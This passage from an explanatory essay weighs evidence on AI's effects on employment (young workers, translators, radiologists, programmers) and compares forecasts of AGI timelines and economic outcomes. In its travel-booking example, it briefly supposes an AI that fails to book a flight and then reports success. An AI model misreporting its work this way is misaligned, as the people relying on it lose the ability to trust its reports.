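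Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Exposed jobs tend to require degrees, so anything else that hurt recent graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, could look like an effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 to 9 percentage points. In another version of their sample, it shrinks to 6 points, which they can't distinguish from zero. However, if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, this adjustment also removes part of the effect they want to measure.

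Jobs exposed to AI were also falling behind less exposed ones before ChatGPT was released. They had boomed during the pandemic, gaining 13 points on the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The end of that boom could explain the first 13 points of the fall, but not the other 17 or so.

A bigger problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell behind by 13.2 points in the ADP sample but by 2.2 points in a large government survey, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, say the difference between the two sources comes mostly from education, healthcare and public administration. They also concede that estimates that adjust for changes in each firm's hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

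AI is a plausible cause of the widening gap, especially since the gap has outlasted the rise in interest rates. But the size of AI's effect is very uncertain, and the 19 per cent figure is probably too high for the country as a whole.

### Studies that found no clear effect

The Budget Lab at Yale University examines the whole workforce, using a monthly government survey. Its researchers reason that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations most at risk, as they explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. They measure how much the mix of occupations has changed with a dissimilarity index:

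*D* = ½ Σ |*s*ᵢ(*t*) − *s*ᵢ(0)|

*s*ᵢ(0) is occupation *i*'s share of all workers at the start, and *s*ᵢ(*t*) is its share later. *D* is the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the original mix. If clerks fall from 40 to 38 per cent of workers and nurses rise from 60 to 62 per cent, *D* is 2 per cent.

In October 2025, the Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change had begun before AI was in wide use (beSpacific, *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, 2025). An update a year later still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026).

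Friedman objects in *AI and Jobs* that tools like this index can't show how AI is changing work. The index counts job titles, so it wouldn't change if AI took over most of an accountant's tasks and she kept her job. But it does measure the replacement of workers, which is what the dispute over jobs is about.

The Yale result is compatible with a real effect on young workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57 per cent of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Even if AI caused the entire 19 per cent gap, the missing jobs would be only about 1 per cent of all jobs in the sample, which would be hard to detect in the index.

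Evidence on recent graduates is mixed. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026 and says AI may be partly responsible. Fairlie and Wu (2026) tested this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using government survey data from June to August 2026, when many graduates are looking for their first job. Unemployment among recent graduates was no higher than in previous summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without a degree.

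Fairlie and Wu also counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Including them added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but there was still no significant rise in 2026. They found some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that suit remote work, which gives some support to that rival explanation for the ADP gap. But both studies could be right, because graduates who settle for a job that doesn't need a degree would count as employed in this study but would be missing from exposed jobs in the ADP data.

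The Brookings review *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. That caution seems right about the cause of young workers' difficulties, but the absence of a clear national effect is not evidence that nothing is happening to them.

### Radiologists and translators

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan describes this as a prediction that radiologists would be basically extinct in five years, and notes that their employment has grown. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

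Besides reading images, radiologists talk to patients and other doctors, decide which scans to order and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Narayanan adds that when scans become faster and cheaper to read, doctors order more of them. Radiology is therefore good evidence against the idea that a job disappears once AI masters its most famous task, but it doesn't show what would happen if AI mastered the rest.

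Translation is a harder case for Narayanan. He and Kapoor reported substantial job losses among translators in their 2025 essay, but in July 2026 he said that the number of translators had "remained more or less stable". Official figures support the later statement, showing about 77,000 interpreters and translators in the US in 2019 and about 75,000 in 2024. But in 2019 the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected their number to grow by 20 per cent over the following decade, and by 2024 it expected growth of only 2 per cent.

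The economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes estimated how machine translation affected the growth of translation jobs by comparing US areas with different levels of Google Translate use. They concluded that, without machine translation, the country would have gained about 28,000 more of these jobs between 2010 and 2023. Employment can therefore be stable even though AI has kept many translation jobs from being created.

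Head counts also don't show falling income. Many translators, for example, are freelancers, who can lose half their commissions and still be counted as translators. In a 2024 survey of members of the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36 per cent of translators said they had lost work because of generative AI, and 43 per cent said it had reduced their income. Members who had lost work may have been more likely to respond, so these figures could be too high.

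Narayanan attributes the stable numbers to an almost unlimited demand for translation. He is probably right about the demand, but it protects translators' jobs only if the extra work still requires human translators. Much of the growth in translation has been in uses like reading a menu on holiday, for which people don't hire a translator.

### Software engineers and bank tellers

Narayanan sees software engineering as an early indicator for other professions because engineers adopted AI quickly. He divides the job into deciding, executing and delivering. Deciding means finding out what customers need and planning what to build. Executing means coding and debugging. Delivering includes testing the software, fitting it into customers' systems, maintaining it and understanding it well enough to take responsibility for it.

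If AI made executing, about a third of the work by his estimate, instantaneous and changed nothing else, an engineer could do

1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5

times as much, far from the tenfold gain that some people expect. He argues that the rest may even be growing, since more code means more to plan, test and maintain.

The one-third estimate is rough and describes how engineers used to spend their time. It doesn't rule out AI helping with the other two-thirds, and agents can already run tests and fix some of what they break.

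The employment figures partly support Narayanan. Government statistics distinguish programmers, who mainly write code, from software developers, who also design systems. The Washington Post reported in March 2025 that the number of programmers had fallen by more than a quarter in two years, while the number of developers had barely changed. Narayanan says demand for the two jobs began to diverge more than twenty years ago, and he expects similar splits in other fields.

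But beginners have done much worse than developers as a whole. The first edition of the Stanford study found that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 per cent from its peak in late 2022. Software job advertisements on the recruitment site Indeed have fallen too, and in mid-2025 were about 35 per cent below their level in early 2020. Most of that fall came in 2022 and 2023, before coding agents were very useful, so AI can't have caused all of it. Yet the gap for young workers in the ADP data remains when the researchers exclude computer occupations, so a slump in the technology industry can't fully explain it either.

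Companies have often blamed layoffs on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor examined such claims about software engineers and found that every company they studied was under financial pressure, which made AI a convenient excuse. This is a good reason to distrust the announcements, but it doesn't prove that AI played no part, since a company short of money has the most reason to try replacing staff with AI.

Narayanan also uses bank tellers to argue that automation can create jobs. Cash machines took over much of their work but made branches cheaper to run. The economist James Bessen found that the average number of tellers in an urban US branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. The total number of tellers kept growing slowly, to more than half a million.

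By 2023, however, the United States had only about 350,000 tellers, because online and mobile banking meant customers no longer needed to visit a branch. Cash machines had made the tellers' remaining tasks more valuable, but online banking removed the need for most of those tasks. A job can therefore survive one wave of automation for decades and then shrink in the next, which is closer to what theahura expects.

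### Why pay and employment can move in opposite directions

Job counts alone can give a misleading picture of how workers are doing. In the United States, computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Over about forty years, accounting clerks' pay rose by 39 per cent while their number fell by 32 per cent, whereas inventory clerks' pay fell by 13 per cent while their number rose by 175 per cent. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to whether the automated tasks were the ones that needed the most expertise.

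Software took over filing and simple arithmetic from accounting clerks and left them with the difficult problems. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so those who could earned more. In warehouses, scanners and software took over the complicated tracking and pricing, leaving workers mostly counting and stocking. Many more people could do that work, which increased employment and held down pay.

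Autor and Thompson tested this idea on 303 US occupations from 1980 to 2018. They measured the expertise each task needed by how specialised the words in its description were. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, a large change, pay rose by about 18 per cent and employment tended to fall. Separately, occupations that lost tasks tended to lose both jobs and pay.

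If AI took over only an accountant's bookkeeping, she might therefore earn more, though there would be fewer accounting jobs. If AI instead gave the advice on risk and left her to collect documents from clients, firms could hire someone with less training, and her pay would probably fall even if the number of jobs grew.

So far, base pay in the ADP data has varied little with jobs' exposure to AI, even where young people's employment has fallen. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be automating both expert and simpler tasks, so that the effects on pay cancel out, or that employers are slow to change salaries. Their data also leave out bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of pay in many exposed jobs.

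### What would separate the two positions

None of these figures can yet show whether the normal technology thesis or the full-range view is right, because both are compatible with small effects while AI can do only part of most jobs. Thompson quotes François Chollet as saying that AI still can't do any job from 2022 from start to finish without supervision, "not even translator or customer support associate". If that is still true, theahura should also expect stable employment.

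Rising productivity or pay wouldn't show whether AI can match everything people can do. The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, points out that the internet helped speed up productivity growth in the late 1990s while unemployment was low and wages were rising. And in some models of automation, pay keeps rising until AI can do the last few tasks.

The most informative evidence would come from an occupation that AI can do from start to finish while demand for its output is growing. The number of people in an occupation is

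*N* = *Q*/*p*

where *Q* is how much of its output customers buy and *p* is how much each worker produces. If AI makes translators four times as productive and customers want four times as much translation, the number of translators stays the same. This is how Narayanan explains the survival of radiologists and translators. But the formula assumes that every translation needs some human work. Once none does, *Q* could grow a hundredfold without creating a single job.

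If translators disappeared while the number of words translated kept rising, that would be strong evidence that rising demand doesn't protect people from AI that can do their whole job. If customers still hired translators even though AI could do everything a translator does, that would count against theahura's claim that AI ends up with every job it does better. Researchers would need to track the amount of work as well as the number of workers, since employment can also fall because demand falls.

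New occupations would provide a different test. Narayanan's account will look much better if jobs evaluating and directing AI multiply and people still hold them ten years later, while theahura's will look much better if companies give new kinds of work to AI from the beginning. Even if people get the new jobs, they may not be the people who lost the old ones. Autor and Thompson note that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers.

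If the gap for young workers spread to experienced ones, that would also be revealing, because it would suggest AI was learning what people pick up through practice. But the 24-year-olds whom firms aren't hiring today will be missing from the experienced workforce in ten years, even if AI never improves. Better evidence would be firms dismissing experienced staff, or no longer recruiting them from other firms, in jobs where there was still plenty of work to do.

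## What each side and outside forecasters predict

Employment figures don't yet show which view is right, but both sides have also made predictions with dates, and some of these can be checked soon. Outside forecasters have made many more.

### The joint statement

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft. The statement grew out of a workshop that July, where some of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years. They were surprised to find none, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

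Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. They define this as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and so can do virtually everything people can do, faster and cheaper. Until then, people whose tasks AI takes over can probably switch to other tasks, and industries will hand over work gradually as they come to trust the systems.

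They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. It would be better than people at moving to new tasks, so people could no longer escape automation by switching tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor endorse this argument, which is very close to theahura's argument about new jobs. They accept that in such a world their thesis would have failed or stopped being useful.

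The *AI as Normal Technology* authors think nobody will build strong AGI in a laboratory by making language models larger, because it will need feedback from real use, which will limit the pace of development. If strong AGI comes gradually, they think their framework might still help along the way, but they consider the end point too distant to plan for. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. They added that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat earlier, especially if it spent a long time matching the best people at most jobs but not all of them.

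The two sides therefore agree about what strong AGI would mean if it came soon, but disagree about whether it will. The question of what AI will be able to do is thus more important than "AI as Normal Technology" suggested. Narayanan and Kapoor can still hold that AI slightly short of strong AGI would change the economy slowly.

### How the predictions stand a year later

All six authors thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would outscore human experts on every benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They thought the same might be true of all three versions of ARC-AGI. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had near-perfect scores on all three ARC-AGI versions, though on the third only with the adapted setup. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam could still improve. The prediction is on track, and the ARC-AGI part came true early. This doesn't contradict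 Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since they had said that a high score on these tests doesn't make the underlying job easy to automate.

The prediction about routine tasks is much harder to check because it is compatible with either outcome. None of the authors would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but wouldn't book London by accident, whereas an AI might get lost on the page, fail to book anything and then report success. But the *AI 2027* team expects such flaws to disappear within ten years and perhaps within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to last much longer.

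According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. In Epoch's office tests in November, no model met the standard for employees, which suggests that no such assistant exists yet. The tests don't settle the question, though, because a model that can't plan research might still manage easier tasks such as booking travel.

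Both sides predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Within a year of that prediction, AI had settled major open problems in mathematics. In the prediction's defense, mathematics needs no experiments, people chose the problems, and AI agents have done badly when asked to produce publishable research of their own. Even so, both sides clearly expected less progress than this.

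The agreement that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 also no longer holds. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. They assume nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its three authors' median forecasts were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By that November, they had moved two to four years later. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that in 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier.

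The biggest reason for the latest change was METR's estimate of how quickly Anthropic's models are improving. Lifland and colleagues calculate that help from AI has made AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 per cent. In response, they extended several recent trends, most of which suggest that AI will become able to replace the best human AI researchers between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These methods are less independent than they look, because several use the same data from the same company. A single measurement can move a forecast by years, so later measurements might well move it back.

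### Dates for AI that can do everything

Outside forecasters tend to give later dates, but the dates depend heavily on what AI has to do. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel in April and May 2026. The table compares their results with the AI Futures Project's.

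| Forecasters | What AI must be able to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2116 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens this century |
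| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | Median of 2047, if it happens this century |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Virtually all tasks, better than top experts | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The 69-year gap between the researchers' two answers makes little sense. An occupation consists of tasks, so AI that could do every task could also do every occupation. AI Impacts told the researchers to consider feasibility, not adoption, so they shouldn't have added time for regulation or employers' caution.

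Different researchers answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the contradictory answers. Those asked about occupations had also just considered several specific jobs, which may have reminded them of difficult cases. Respondents may also have pictured a list of exam questions when asked about "all tasks" and a surgeon when asked about "all occupations". The answers also change quickly. In a survey a year earlier, the date for all tasks had been 2060.

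AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two questions and recommends reporting a range instead of a single year. On that analysis, researchers gave a 20 per cent chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. This range is a better summary than either median because it shows how uncertain the researchers were.

The 2026 panel considered a lower standard for AI. It excluded physical work and allowed AI to cost up to five times as much as a person. AI had to beat only the 90th percentile of professionals as they performed in 2025, so people using better AI tools in 2040 wouldn't raise the standard. Most importantly, AI could meet the standard while failing at a tenth of the tasks in every job. In the bicycle economy, where every task is essential, people would stay employed and well paid doing that last tenth.

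The dates of 2050 and 2047 also apply only if such AI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of it arriving by 2050 at

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or 40 per cent. For the chance to reach 50 per cent overall, the chance on the assumption that it happens this century has to reach 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 per cent. The median expert gave 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, so the date would be in the late 2050s.

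Panellists were forecasting when most of the panel would agree that such AI exists, which could be later than when it first exists. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute had to revise an earlier report on the panel after presenting such answers as plain probabilities.

The same panel rated how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would rank with electricity, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. That was the most likely single rating, but experts gave an equal chance that AI would be more important than electricity, comparable to agriculture or even the rise of humans.

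### What economists expect from very capable AI

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 69 economists to make forecasts on the assumption that AI will soon surpass people at most tasks. If capability alone determines AI's economic effects, these economists should forecast an upheaval. The researchers also surveyed 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, between October 2025 and February 2026.

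Participants considered three levels that AI might reach by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, writes prize-worthy books, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

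On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 per cent chance, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent. They then forecast the US economy, both without assuming a particular scenario and assuming the rapid one. The table gives their median forecasts for 2050, two decades after AI would have reached the level described in the rapid scenario.

| | Recent figure | Economists' overall forecast | Economists, rapid scenario | AI experts, rapid scenario |
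|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 54.0% |
| Labour share of income | 55.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 40.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Economists' overall forecasts show no sharp break with the past, although their growth forecast of 2.5 per cent is higher than official long-run forecasts. The rapid scenario would bring large changes, including about 10 million jobs lost to AI, but each has a precedent. The US economy grew by about 4 per cent a year in the two decades after 1951, and the richest tenth held 80 per cent of wealth in the late 1930s. Even the AI experts' growth forecast of 5.3 per cent is far below the 18 or 30 per cent that some models of full automation produce.

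The economists gave reasons similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's. They most often mentioned that industries took decades to benefit from electricity, cars and personal computers. They also pointed to an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

Karger and colleagues also tested whether economists disagree mainly about how capable AI will become or about its effects. They used each person's range of forecasts to separate the two, and found that most of the disagreement about the long run concerns effects. A simpler comparison supports this. When the economists were all told to assume the same rapid progress, their combined 80 per cent range for the share of adults in the labour force in 2030 widened from about 8 percentage points to 11. It should have narrowed if they disagreed mainly about capability.

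These economists disagreed most about what would happen once AI had a given set of capabilities, which is good evidence against theahura's claim that the only fundamental disagreement left is about what AI will be able to do.

The survey is weaker evidence about full automation. The rapid scenario has AI surpassing people at most tasks, and in models with weak links, wages can rise or collapse depending on whether AI can do most tasks or all of them. An economist who doubted the scenario might also have pictured something milder than the description. Participants spent about eight hours on the survey, but of the 4,866 experts contacted, only 69 economists and 52 AI experts took part. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, though adjusting for experience and region made little difference.

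### Who has been wrong, and in which direction

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI's progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly, since what they promised within six months tended to take 6 to 18 months.

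Todd includes his own mistakes. He expected AI to reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, a higher score than most forecasters predicted. It reached 94 per cent by September. He thinks he went wrong partly by assuming that the faster progress since 2024 might not last, and partly by misreading the shape of the curve. While a score is low and doubling at a steady rate, it takes as long to rise from 2 to 4 per cent as from 10 to 20.

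Forecasts were most wrong about famous mathematical problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

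Even *AI 2027*, which many readers thought wildly aggressive, was only somewhat too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and they raised this to about 75 per cent in July. They were assessing their own forecast, but Todd cites a similar range of 70 to 90 per cent.

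Forecasters also underestimated how much people would use AI and pay for it. Most expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work by the end of 2025, but the true figure was 5.7 per cent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters did, however, correctly expect no large effect on growth or employment by now.

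This record gives good reason to suspect that the economists' 14 per cent chance of rapid progress is too low. But even if they became certain of the rapid scenario, they wouldn't predict explosive growth, as their median forecast for 2050 would still be growth of 3.5 per cent. They would expect much faster growth only if they also changed their views on economics.

A forecaster can also predict the technology well but its effects badly, as Kokotajlo did. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of how AI would develop. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader in 2025 could have mistaken it for a slightly garbled history of the previous four years. But Kokotajlo also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026. Nothing on that scale has happened.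 When researchers had a chatbot quietly argue with its users for eight weeks, the users' opinions barely changed.

A few companies with enormous budgets decide how quickly AI improves, and that improvement has followed fairly steady trends. Its effects on society depend on how millions of people respond, and they may ignore it, resist it or use it in ways nobody expected. Kokotajlo's success in predicting the technology is therefore a good reason to take his dates for capable AI seriously, but a weaker reason to trust his predictions about its social effects. Other forecasters correctly expected little change in employment by 2026, but AI still couldn't do most jobs from start to finish, so their success is also limited evidence about what will happen if it can.
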